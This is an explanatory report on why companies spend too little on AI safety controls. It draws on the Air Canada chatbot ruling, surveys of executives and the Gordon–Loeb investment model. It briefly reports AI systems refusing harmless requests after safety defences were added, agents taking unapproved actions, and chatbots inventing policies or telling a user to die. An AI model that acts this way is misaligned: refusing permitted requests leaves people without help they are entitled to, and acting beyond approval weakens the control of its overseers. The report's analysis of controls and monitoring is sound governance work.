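# Why organisations under-invest in AI safety controls

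## What safety controls are and what it means to under-invest in them

A safety control is any measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Examples include testing before release, filters on what the system writes, limits on what it can do, human approval, monitoring, and a plan for when something goes wrong. Companies that build or use AI decide how much to spend on these controls, subject to legal requirements. A company under-invests when it spends less than the possible harm would justify, so whether a given company is under-investing depends on whose harm one counts.

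In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its support chatbot accurate. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight there from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and asked for the difference. Air Canada refused, though an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, but the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02.

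Air Canada never disclosed what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case is not evidence about modern language models in particular. The same kind of failure happened again in April 2025, when the support bot for Cursor, a coding tool, invented a company policy. *Courts to Companies* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, covers the episode.

Air Canada was the deployer here, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own products or operations. A developer builds the model and supplies it to others. Some companies are both, but most deployers build no models and choose among those built by others. Ryanair tried five models on 12,000 real customer questions before it picked one, according to an Amazon Web Services case study that PYMNTS's *Ryanair’s AI Resolves 80% of Customer Chats Without Humans* summarises.

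The C$812.02 is the visible part of Air Canada's private loss, the share of the harm that the company itself pays for. Most of this small sum, C$650.88, refunded what Moffatt had overpaid, and the rest was interest and a filing fee. The private loss also includes staff time and bad publicity. External harm is the share that falls on others and that the company does not pay for. It includes the time Moffatt spent on months of emails, which the award did not cover, and would include the losses of any passenger who read the same reply, paid full fare and gave up at the first refusal. External harm can also fall on people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systems that produce fake intimate images, which harm the person pictured, who may never have used the system.

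### The main kinds of control

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) starts from a catalogue by MIT researchers, who sorted 831 measures from 13 earlier frameworks into governance, technical, operational and transparency controls. For a refund chatbot, it is easier to group the controls by stage of the system's life.

Only the developer can change how the model learns, and a deployer gets the model that results. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, or train the model on examples of attacks so that it resists them later.

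Both can test the system. The simplest test is to ask it questions with known answers and count the mistakes. If Air Canada had asked its chatbot about claims made after travel and compared the reply with its own web page, it could have found the error before any customer saw it. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways to make the system misbehave. Neither method proves that a system is safe, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team with little time or access can miss serious faults.

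Once the system is running, a filter (usually a second, smaller piece of software) reads each incoming message or outgoing reply and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. Permission limits restrict what the system can do, whatever it writes. They matter most for an agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools. For example, an agent with access to the payment system can send a customer a mistaken refund, while a chatbot that only answers questions can only mislead the customer about one. Human approval requires an employee to approve the system's output before it takes effect. Its known weakness is automation bias, people's habit of trusting the machine more than they should. Access controls decide who may use the system, and a staged release opens it to a small group before everyone else.

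Monitoring means watching the system while it is in use. Incident response is what the company does about a failure, such as correcting a chatbot's answer, switching off the feature, compensating people and reporting what happened. Governance includes naming a responsible manager and keeping records. It doesn't fix failures directly, but it often determines whether anyone carries out the other controls. Because each control misses some failures, Bengio and colleagues describe layering several so that one catches what another misses.

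Companies respond to AI failures in ways that existing catalogues don't list. Popchanovska and colleagues used automated extraction to collect responses from 6,893 news articles about AI incidents, and about 40 per cent of the labels they assigned fell outside MIT's original categories. Many of these responses were safety controls, such as restrictions on the system or corrections to it. Another new category, avoidance and denial, does not count as a safety control. Air Canada's argument that it could not be held responsible for its own chatbot seems to belong in that category.

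### What controls cost

Basic filters cost very little to run. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) puts the computing cost at US$0.17 to US$2.77 per million requests for simple classifiers, and at up to 80 times the lowest figure, or about US$14, for a larger model. Ryanair's chatbot handles 120,000 chats a day. If each chat ran to ten messages, the US$14 filter would cost about US$6,000 a year in computing, which is negligible for an airline. That estimate covers only the time a rented server is working, and leaves out idle machines and the engineers who set up and maintain the filter.

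Staff time is the larger expense. PYMNTS reports that Ryanair's chatbot resolves 80 per cent of conversations without a human agent and, together with the phone system, has saved more than 500,000 agent hours. Sending refund questions back to staff would lose part of that saving. If refund questions made up 5 per cent of chats, employees would have to handle 6,000 more conversations a day.

Controls also slow the system down, by an amount that depends on how thorough they are. In tests reported in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), checking the incoming message typically added 11 to 15 milliseconds, which no customer would notice, while having a second model review the reply before delivery added 0.9 to 1.2 seconds. Ryanair's system answers in 2.9 seconds, so such a review would make customers wait about a third longer. The delay may be shrinking.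 *RealGuard* (2026) reports a checker that takes 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for an older one of the same size, and is slightly more accurate, though the new method's developers took these measurements themselves.

Controls can also wrongly refuse useful requests. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six small open models, measuring how well each one blocked unsafe requests and how much it impaired the models' usefulness. Without any added defence, the models complied with between 7.5 and 31.5 per cent of unsafe requests. The most effective defence, Self-Defend, has the model examine a request before answering it, and it reduced that range to between 0 and 8.5 per cent. But on one of the six models it also refused more than half of a set of harmless questions that contained sensitive words. A bereaved passenger asking what documents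 prove a death could be refused in the same way. Small open models are quite different from what a large airline would use today, so the exact rates may not carry over, but the trade-off between blocking unsafe requests and answering harmless ones probably does.

Safety controls can also have two drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. Testing takes time, and Bengio and colleagues note that a developer who delays a release to do more of it risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Some controls also work by removing a feature. A chatbot barred from discussing refunds will never misstate the refund policy, but it will be less useful to people who ask about refunds.

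### Three benchmarks for "too little"

Every control costs something, so more is not always better, and a claim of under-investment needs a benchmark. Three are in common use. Spending can fall short of what is best for the company, counting only its own losses. It can fall short of what is best for the industry, which also counts the losses that one company's failure causes to other companies in it, for instance when passengers read about one airline's bad chatbot and stop using every airline's. Or it can fall short of what is best for society, which counts everyone's losses.

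An invented example illustrates how much these can differ. Suppose a travel company's chatbot gives 1,000 customers a year wrong advice about refunds. Each loses US$300 in ways that benefit nobody, such as hours on the phone or a trip they would not otherwise have taken. Fifty of them pursue the matter and win, and each claim costs the company US$1,000 in compensation and staff time. The other 950 bear their own losses, which total US$285,000. Rivals lose US$40,000 a year because their own customers go back to phoning. A control that would prevent all of this, such as a weekly check of the chatbot's refund answers with staff handling the unclear cases, costs US$120,000 a year.

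| Benchmark | Whose losses count | Yearly loss without the control | Is the control worth US$120,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the company | The company's | US$50,000 | No |
| Best for the industry | The company's and its rivals' | US$90,000 | No |
| Best for society | Everyone's | US$375,000 | Yes |

A company that skips the control spends the right amount for its own interests but still under-invests by society's measure, even if no one there is careless or ignorant. The three benchmarks disagree only at prices between US$40,000, where the control is worth buying by all of them, and US$400,000, where it is worth buying by none.

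The sums leave out fares that customers overpay and the company keeps, because that money changes hands but is not lost to society. But those fares can bring the company a little revenue, which gives it less reason to fix the error. The sums are hard to do in practice because outsiders rarely know how many customers a chatbot has misled or what share of them complained, and the company may not know either.

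### Three things that are not under-investment

A missing policy document is easy to mistake for under-investment in safety controls. Documents can be a sign of spending on controls, but they are a poor measure of it. A small travel agency may have no written AI policy but a chatbot that can only quote the agency's current refund page, while a large agency may have a long policy that nobody applies to its chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer about refunds even though the correct rule was on the airline's website, one click away.

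Low spending can also be the right response to a low risk. A chatbot that only gives out baggage dimensions and airport opening hours can at worst waste a few hours of a customer's time, so a company that spends almost nothing on safety controls for it may still meet all three benchmarks. A comparison of two companies' safety budgets is therefore almost meaningless unless it also considers what their systems do.

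The opposite mistake is to take a large budget as proof of protection. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 68 documented failures of chatbots and similar systems, with the Air Canada case among its sources, and tested whether ten moderation products would have flagged the conversations. Commercial moderation services from large technology companies caught between 10 and 49 per cent. The most common type of failure was false information, and a filter with no access to the true refund policy cannot recognise a false statement of it. General-purpose language models caught 75 to 90 per cent when given a description of the hazards. The percentages deserve some caution, though the reason the filters missed false information does not depend on them. The sample is small and covers only public incidents, the tools date from early 2025, and the researchers work for Giskard, which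 sells AI testing.

Some defences make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues found that a defence which rewords the user's request before the model answers raised one model's compliance with unsafe requests from 7.5 to 31.5 per cent. A company could therefore spend money on safety and increase the risk. Only spending on controls that reduce the harm in question should count towards each benchmark. For a refund chatbot, a cheap check of its answers against the refund page may reduce harm more than an expensive filter for offensive language.

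### What might move spending

A company has reason to buy controls that reduce its own losses, until the next control would cost more than it saves the company. Competition could reduce this spending if a slower launch loses customers, or increase it if customers compare safeguards before they buy. Legal duties can set a minimum that also applies to rivals. Liability lets injured people recover their losses, so the company bears some of the harm it causes others. Insurers may charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. A safer company could benefit from brand trust if buyers can tell that it is safer. Government and defence buyers can require controls in a contract, but they can also ask a supplier to remove some.

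## What companies say they have in place, and how far to believe it

Before asking what would make companies spend more on safety controls, we should check that they spend too little. The evidence on how companies govern AI includes many surveys of executives and a few reviews of what companies publish, but none of those discussed here reports how much money companies spend on controls. They show that many companies fail to carry out their own rules, but leave largely open whether those companies under-invest.

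### What executives report

In September 2026 EY (2026), one of the largest accounting firms, released a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than US$1 billion. Neely (2026) reports in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* that 98 per cent had a formal AI governance policy, but 47 per cent acknowledged bypassing governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. The survey also found that 26 per cent could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems.

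*AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes the 47 per cent as people who know that their organisation has bypassed its processes to deploy AI faster. An executive who remembers one shortcut counts the same as one who sees them every week, so the figure doesn't show how often organisations do this. Even if EY had picked its 202 respondents at random, chance could move the figure by about seven points either way.

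EY also asked about assurance reviews, which check whether a system and its controls work as intended. Of the companies that used them, 92 per cent found problems, and the findings changed decisions about deployment. This is probably the most useful figure in the survey, but it also suits EY, which sells assurance. Jackson and McLain (2026) discuss the results for EY in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, and one of them helps to lead its AI assurance work in the Americas.

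An earlier online poll, commissioned by EY (2026) and conducted between 30 January and 17 February 2026, covered 500 US business leaders, all at director level or above in technology companies with at least 5,000 staff. The headline finding was that 85 per cent put speed to market before exhaustive vetting, but the question offered a lopsided choice. One answer combined speed to market with managing regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolves. The other, which 15 per cent chose, was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". A leader whose company tests a product for a month, then releases it to a few customers and monitors the results, would have to choose the first answer, even though a staged release is itself a safety control.

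Respondents to the same poll reported that 52 per cent of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders could halt a high-priority project on their own authority if it failed safety or ethical standards, while 42 per cent said this needed the board or the chief executive.

Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, surveyed 950 senior leaders in ten US industries between 23 February and 18 March 2026. *The AI proof gap* (2026) reports that 78 per cent "lack strong confidence" that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. That presumably includes people who were fairly confident. A Grant Thornton press release uses "full confidence" instead, and the headline of Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* drops the qualifier,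 which makes the finding sound stronger. A more concrete shortfall is that only 20 per cent of the organisations had a tested plan for responding to an AI failure. However, only 5 per cent let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review.

OneTrust, which sells software for governing AI, asked survey respondents to rate how complete their organisation's AI risk management was. Only 17 per cent chose the top level, at which governance is built into AI projects from the start. In the same survey, 47 per cent said their organisation encouraged the use of agents with defined controls in place, and another 40 per cent said it encouraged them while the controls were still developing. *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved*, Help Net Security's September 2026 article on the results, does not give the sample size.

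The largest of these surveys is also the vaguest. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported its results in November. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above US$500 million, and 87 per cent agreed that their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. This is weak evidence about AI controls, because few managers would deny that anything they run could be managed better. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46 per cent reported security, privacy or compliance problems. Without the same figure for companies that moved slowly, we can't tell how much speed contributed to those problems.

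Smaller companies appear to have much less in place. *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025) reports a poll by BSI, the British standards body, of more than 850 business leaders in seven countries in August 2025. Overall, 24 per cent had an AI governance programme, compared with 34 per cent among organisations with 250 or more staff. Thirty per cent had a process for assessing AI risks and 29 per cent had one for managing AI incidents. BSI also reports that the share controlling AI use through formal processes rose from 15 to 47 per cent in six months, while the share that included AI risks in their wider compliance duties fell from 60 to 49 per cent. Neither trend deserves much weight, because practice is unlikely to have moved so far in opposite directions and BSI's earlier poll covered a different mix of people and countries.

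Surveys that ask about a written policy disagree nearly as widely. A survey by the compliance firm Schellman put the figure at 57 per cent, according to CIO Dive. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* reports 43 per cent from a poll of just over 200 professionals. EY's 98 per cent is for billion-dollar public companies and can't be assumed to hold for others.

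### What companies publish

Outsiders can check published documents, but not survey answers. In August 2026, JUST Capital, a US non-profit organisation that ranks companies on public priorities, reviewed 1,002 of the largest US-based companies for nine kinds of AI-related disclosure. According to its *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, 498 companies disclosed none of the nine and only Salesforce disclosed them all. Board oversight of AI was the most common, at 26 per cent. Only 14 per cent published a policy that mentions human oversight, and 10 per cent had one on preventing harm, deception or manipulation. The nine also include staff training and community investment, so a company's total is not a safety score.

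The Thomson Reuters Foundation reviewed 1,000 companies in 13 sectors and several regions. Fowler, in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, reports that 48 per cent disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines. Of the companies with a strategy, 76 per cent reported oversight by management, but only 41 per cent made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them. Employees can't follow a policy they haven't seen, so this is fairly direct evidence that some policies have little practical effect. However, some companies may share their policies with staff without disclosing that they do. Fowler's summary gives 38 per cent as the share of US companies that have published an AI policy, but the body of the article gives that figure for the Americas as a whole.

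Disclosure is rarer still among smaller listed companies. ISS, which advises investors on how to vote their shares, examined the public disclosures of 3,048 US companies for *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026). It found that 8 per cent disclosed board oversight of AI and 9 per cent disclosed an AI policy. Company size explains part of the gap between these figures and EY's 98 per cent. In 2025, according to ISS-Corporate, 24 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI policies or frameworks, compared with 6 per cent of companies in the much broader Russell 3000.

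Most of the remaining difference is probably due to companies that have a policy but don't publish it. Companies seem more willing to warn investors about AI than to describe their controls. Fowler cites a count in which 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, three times the share that disclosed a policy. A company that publishes nothing may have no controls, or may have good ones that it sees no benefit in describing.

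### Why incident rates run from 8 to 99 per cent

Controls that are too weak should lead to failures, which the surveys also cover, but the reported rates differ widely. In McKinsey's survey on trust in AI, about 8 per cent of organisations reported an AI incident. EY (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 leaders at organisations that use agents in July and August 2026, and 99 per cent reported an agent "issue or near miss".

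Two other surveys fall near the top of the range. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) covers an IBM survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* covers a survey of 750 enterprise leaders by AvePoint, a data-management software company. Differences in definitions account for much of the spread.

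| Survey | What counted | Share reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| EY, 202 large US public companies (Neely) | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| EY, 500 US technology leaders | A confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data through unauthorised AI tools | 45% |
| OneTrust (Help Net Security) | An AI system took an unapproved action | Nearly half |
| IBM (IT-Online) | An AI incident that reached the board or top executives | About 80% |
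| AvePoint (IDM) | A security breach related to generative AI | 89.5% |
| EY, 1,754 users of agents | An agent issue or near miss that needed intervention, including errors blocked in time | 99% |

EY's 99 per cent includes cases in which a control worked, and EY did not measure severity. If a permission limit stops an agent from paying an invoice twice, the company has had a near miss and lost nothing.

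EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, a separate 2025 survey of 975 executives, reports that 99 per cent of companies had lost money to AI-related risks, with an average loss of US$4.4 million. The second most common risk was harm to the company's sustainability goals. An output filter or a human approver would not reduce the electricity that an AI system uses, so some of these losses may have little to do with safety controls.

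Incident counts fall sharply when only serious incidents are included. IT-Online's *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (2026) describes another IBM survey, in which 2,000 technology executives reported an average of 54 agent incidents a year. IBM counted any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct as an incident. Only 17 per cent took more than four hours to contain, which leaves about nine serious incidents a year.

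Asking whether a company has had "at least one" incident also makes companies that use a lot of AI look less safe. If each system independently has a 5 per cent chance of an incident in a given year, a company with 50 systems has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Differences in monitoring distort the comparison further, because a company that can't detect unauthorised agents won't report what they did. A high incident rate can therefore mean weak controls, heavy use or good detection, and the published percentages don't separate them.

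### Who asks and who answers

Most of the survey sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measure. BSI certifies companies against an AI management standard, and AvePoint and OneTrust sell software. When Deloitte launched services to help companies govern AI agents in August 2026, it cited its own survey's finding that only 21 per cent of companies had mature governance for them (Help Net Security, *Deloitte strengthens AI governance to support trusted enterprise adoption*, 2026). OneTrust released the 2025 edition of its survey together with product updates (Channel Insider, *OneTrust Research & Product Updates Show Need for AI Governance*).

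The figures may still be accurate despite these commercial interests. BSI and Grant Thornton publish their methods, and EY states that its agent survey is self-reported and unweighted, shows only associations and does not assess whether controls are effective. Commercial interest matters more in which questions sponsors choose and how they describe the answers. In Grant Thornton's survey, 7 per cent of organisations still piloting AI were very confident of passing an audit, compared with 74 per cent of those with fully integrated AI. Its report later claims that the integrated group is "10 times more likely to pass", although nobody audited either group.

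Respondents have reasons to shade their answers, usually to look more competent. AvePoint's survey allows a rough check. Of the executives who were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorised access to data through AI, 72 per cent had suffered such an incident in the past year, compared with 62 per cent of the "extremely confident". Stated confidence may be slightly informative, but it is clearly a poor substitute for testing the control.

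Executives may also not know which controls they need. In its 2025 survey, EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, and only 12 per cent got all five right. The share was 11 per cent among chief risk officers and 6 per cent among chief executives. EY decided which answers were right, and some of its choices may be debatable, but these results make it hard to take the same people's maturity ratings at face value.

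The result also depends on which executive answers the survey. Grant Thornton found that 54 per cent of chief operating officers were concerned about regulatory uncertainty over agents, compared with 20 per cent of chief information and technology officers.

The most believable answers are specific and unflattering, because an executive gains little by admitting to a bypassed review, an undetectable agent or an untested response plan. Those admissions are safer to rely on than ratings of confidence or maturity, though the sponsors still chose whom to ask.

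### What a skipped review proves

Even if about half of large US companies really have bypassed their own AI governance, that doesn't show that they under-invest in it. A company might require a two-month review of every AI tool, and a team might skip it for software that summarises internal meetings. If the worst likely error would waste an afternoon, the review wouldn't have been worth doing for the company, the industry or society. The company needs a better policy, and might need a smaller governance budget.

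Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026) summarises interviews by Amazon Web Services researchers with 154 executives at 128 organisations. The interviews suggest that some organisations apply reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days, and that some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. In OneTrust's survey, 33 per cent of respondents also said employees had used unapproved tools because approved ones were not available quickly enough. Amazon sells the computing on which much of this AI runs and gains from faster adoption, so its interest differs from that of a company selling audits. But the explanation is plausible, and where it holds, adding steps to the review would probably lead more people to bypass it.

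A company can also follow its policy and still under-invest. The travel company in the earlier example could have a rule to buy every control that pays for itself. It would then reject the US$120,000 check on refund answers, because the errors cost it only US$50,000 a year, and its customers would go on losing US$285,000. None of these surveys would detect a problem, because the company's practice would match its policy.

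Some of the evidence hints that companies under-invest by their own standards. If 92 per cent of companies that use assurance reviews find problems and act on them, companies without such reviews are probably missing faults they would want to fix. The figure probably overstates what they would find, because companies tend to review their riskiest projects first and a "problem" can be trivial. EY's 2025 survey also found that companies with AI losses above US$10 million had on average 4.5 of ten appropriate controls, while those with losses of US$1 million or less had 6.4. Better controls may have prevented losses, but the companies that lost more may also have been bigger and so had more to lose.

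IBM's survey of Europe and the Middle East provides another hint of under-investment. Among organisations where an AI incident had reached the board or top executives, only 40 per cent reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response. Some of the others may have repaired the faulty system and left the policy alone, which can be reasonable. It still seems likely that some large companies spend less on controls than their own interest would justify, but the surveys don't show how many. They also contain almost no evidence on whether spending meets society's benchmark, because their questions cover harm to the company and hardly ever harm to anyone else.

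### The spending data that would help

Survey answers about spending describe it in general terms or say whether it will rise, without giving amounts. In an EY survey (2025), 50 per cent of organisations were making "significant to extensive investments" in governance frameworks. Corporate Compliance Insights (2026) reports that 90 per cent of the 525 US governance professionals in Schellman's survey said their organisation had allocated funding. In the Vanson Bourne survey, security, privacy, governance and compliance were together the most common area of heavy AI investment, at 47 per cent. In OneTrust's survey, 98 per cent of respondents planned to raise their budgets for technology to govern AI.

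These answers make plain neglect an unlikely explanation, but the companies giving them could have almost any level of protection. A company that raises its budget from US$10,000 to US$11,000 counts the same as one that raises it from US$1 million to US$5 million. AI use is also growing. IBM's technology executives expected AI to rise from just under 15 per cent of IT budgets in 2025 to nearly 25 per cent by 2027. If spending on controls grows more slowly than the use of AI, each system could end up with less protection even if every safety budget rises.

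Useful data would start with individual systems. For a refund chatbot, it would include the yearly cost of each control, including staff time and delay, what the chatbot is allowed to do, how many people use it, and its failures and their costs before and after the company added a control. Comparing the cost of the next control with the losses the company itself would avoid would test the first benchmark. The industry benchmark also requires an estimate of how much business rivals lose after a publicised failure.

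Losses to customers are the hardest to estimate, but a company could do it by checking a random sample of conversations. Suppose the invented travel company's chatbot handles 200,000 refund questions a year and misleads 1,000 customers, of whom only 50 pursue a claim. Staff who checked 2,000 conversations would expect to find about ten wrong answers. That is too few for a precise figure, but enough to show that the yearly total is probably in the hundreds or low thousands, well above the number of claims. At three minutes per conversation, the check would take 100 hours.

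Many companies lack full information even about their own AI spending and risks. In IBM's survey of technology executives, 85 per cent did not have full visibility of their organisation's AI spending in real time, let alone its spending on controls. In IBM's survey of Europe and the Middle East, 98 per cent had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 37 per cent had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. Without such an estimate, a board has little basis for deciding whether another control would pay for itself.

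## Why a company's own interest can stop short of what society needs

Economists who study computer security have a standard model for deciding whether another control would pay for itself. Including other people's losses in the model lets us estimate how far a self-interested company's investment falls short of what is best for society.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list, from a breach. They mention that the model could also apply to other assets, and it needs little change to fit an AI failure. Let v be the probability of a failure if the company adds nothing to the controls it already has, z the amount it spends on further controls, and L the company's loss if the failure happens. In one of the two families of functions that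 Gordon and Loeb study, spending reduces the failure probability to

S(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β

The constants α and β measure how effectively spending reduces the probability. If β is 1 and α is 1 per €1 million, the first €1 million halves the probability, and halving it again takes another €2 million. Returns diminish because a sensible company buys the most effective controls first. A company with a refund chatbot, for example, would check common answers against the refund page before paying staff to read every reply.

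The company chooses z to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, S(z)L + z. When β is 1, an extra euro of spending lowers the expected loss by αvL/(αz + 1)² euros. The company should keep spending until that figure falls to one euro, which happens when (αz + 1)² = αvL, so the best amount is

z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

If αvL is 1 or less, even the first euro prevents less than a euro of loss, and the company should spend nothing.

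The shape of the curve is an assumption, but research on AI offers some support for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches the same mathematical form from a different starting point, assuming that accidents become rarer as a power of the amount of safety training data. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training can reduce, such as unqualified legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, and excludes catastrophes.

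### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has a 40 per cent chance of a serious failure, so v is 0.4. Suppose also that β is 1, α is 1 per €1 million, and the company's private loss from the failure, L, is €10 million. Then αvL is 4 and its square root is 2, so the company does best by spending €1 million, which lowers the probability of failure to 20 per cent.

Suppose the failure also does €30 million of harm to other people, bringing the total loss to €40 million. Counting all of it raises αvL to 16, whose square root is 4. The best spending for society is therefore €3 million, which gives a failure probability of 10 per cent.

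| Spending on controls | Failure probability | Company's expected cost, including the spending | Society's expected cost, including the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 40% | €4.0 million | €16.0 million |
| €1 million | 20% | €3.0 million | €9.0 million |
| €2 million | 13.3% | €3.3 million | €7.3 million |
| €3 million | 10% | €4.0 million | €7.0 million |
| €4 million | 8% | €4.8 million | €7.2 million |

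If the company raised its spending from €1 million to €3 million, it would pay €2 million more and reduce its own expected loss by €1 million, while other people would save €3 million. The extra controls are worth buying for society as a whole, but the company has no financial reason to buy them. At €3 million, its own expected cost is the same as if it had bought no controls.

### The 37 per cent ceiling

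In the example, the company spends €1 million, or 25 per cent of its expected loss of €4 million. That is the most worth spending when β is 1. For other values of β, the maximum share is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 30 per cent when β is 2 and approaches 1/e, about 37 per cent, as β grows. Gordon and Loeb prove the same 37 per cent limit for their second family of functions, v^(αz + 1). In that family, protecting a system that is almost certain to fail costs so much that the best choice can be to spend nothing.

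*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the result to agents, and concludes that a company should spend no more than about a third of the expected harm from an agent's actions on controlling them. This is a reasonable warning against elaborate reviews of trivial actions, but the limit depends heavily on whose harm is counted. In the example, the best amount for society is €3 million. That is more than 37 per cent of the company's expected loss, which comes to €1.5 million, but well below 37 per cent of society's expected loss, which comes to €5.9 million.

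The ceiling also depends on a company being able to buy controls in small amounts, with no fixed starting cost. The invented travel company's weekly check of refund answers is instead all-or-nothing, costing US$120,000 and preventing every error. Such a control is worth buying at any price below the loss it prevents, so the best level of spending can approach 100 per cent of the expected loss.

In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers respond to better defences by investing more themselves, which raises the best level of defensive spending above Gordon and Loeb's. This matters much more for an agent that outsiders try to manipulate than for a chatbot that gets a refund rule wrong. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, because they assume that a company cares only about its average result. Their 37 per cent rule therefore does not apply to a developer whose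 system could do harm on a national scale.

### How much of the harm is external

The usual argument that companies under-invest in AI safety controls has three premises: part of the harm falls on people outside the company, controls cost money now, and nobody else makes up the difference. If all three hold, a company that follows its own interest will tend to spend less than is best for society.

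The first premise is hard to deny, but the gap between what the company spends and what would be best for society depends on how much of the harm falls on others. If the failure in the example cost other people only €2.1 million on top of the company's €10 million, the best spending for society would be €1.2 million, barely more than the company would choose. If the company bore only €2.5 million of the €40 million, it would spend nothing, while the best spending for society would still be €3 million.

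Some economists expect the harm that falls on people outside a company to shrink over time, because injured people sue, regulators impose fines and customers leave. If they are right, a company that looks far enough ahead would already count most of that harm as its own. One objection is that many victims have no claim against the company, or never learn what harmed them.

A control can also harm other people, for example when better security at one company sends attackers to others. The company may then spend more than is best for society. *The Adversarial Discount* cites earlier models in which companies spend too little because breaches spread between them, and others in which attackers' choice of targets can reverse that result. The reversal requires an attacker who can switch targets, so it doesn't apply to ordinary errors.

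### Which harms companies report to investors

Company filings under US securities law offer a partial test of whether harm to others also costs the company money. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If harm to others regularly led to large costs for the company, warnings about it should appear in these filings.

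For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents, and the passages about AI risk in the filings, into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers sorted these incidents into four categories according to whether the filings mentioned the incident's type of risk.

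| Category | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type disclosed after it | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident, so the incident counts as covered. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet didn't mention that type of harm in either filing, so the incident counts as missed.

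In their filings, companies disclosed the risk type for 67 per cent of system failures, in which a system breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack. They disclosed it for only 4 of 169 social system harms (2 per cent), which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power. The gap also appears within individual companies. Before the incidents happened, Alphabet had disclosed the risk type for 66 per cent of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

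The 2 per cent figure depends partly on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. When they repeated the match with seven broad domains instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms missing from the filings fell from 98 to 58 per cent, while the share for system failures stayed at 33 per cent. The broad match seems too generous, because it counts a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as a warning about damage to the news supply. The true gap is probably large, but the figures of 67 and 2 per cent make it look more exact than it is. The study is also a preprint. Its main language model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages, but people did not check most of the labels.

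Companies quickly began to include some external harms in their filings. For discrimination and toxic content that affected whole groups, the share of harms the filings missed fell from 85 per cent before 2024 to 3 per cent from 2024 onwards. People who suffer discrimination can complain, sue or stop using the product. Disinformation rarely gives any one person a claim, which may explain why companies still missed 96 per cent of social system harms after 2023.

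Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, used a stricter test, searching each company's filings over the following 12 months for the incident itself or a legal consequence of it. Of 307 incidents, companies specifically disclosed four and reported a legal consequence of another three. Most of these seven had affected the company's accounts or led to formal legal action. They included cases with losses of about US$304 million at the property company Zillow and US$478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that disclosure rose with severity, but seven cases are too few to rule it out.

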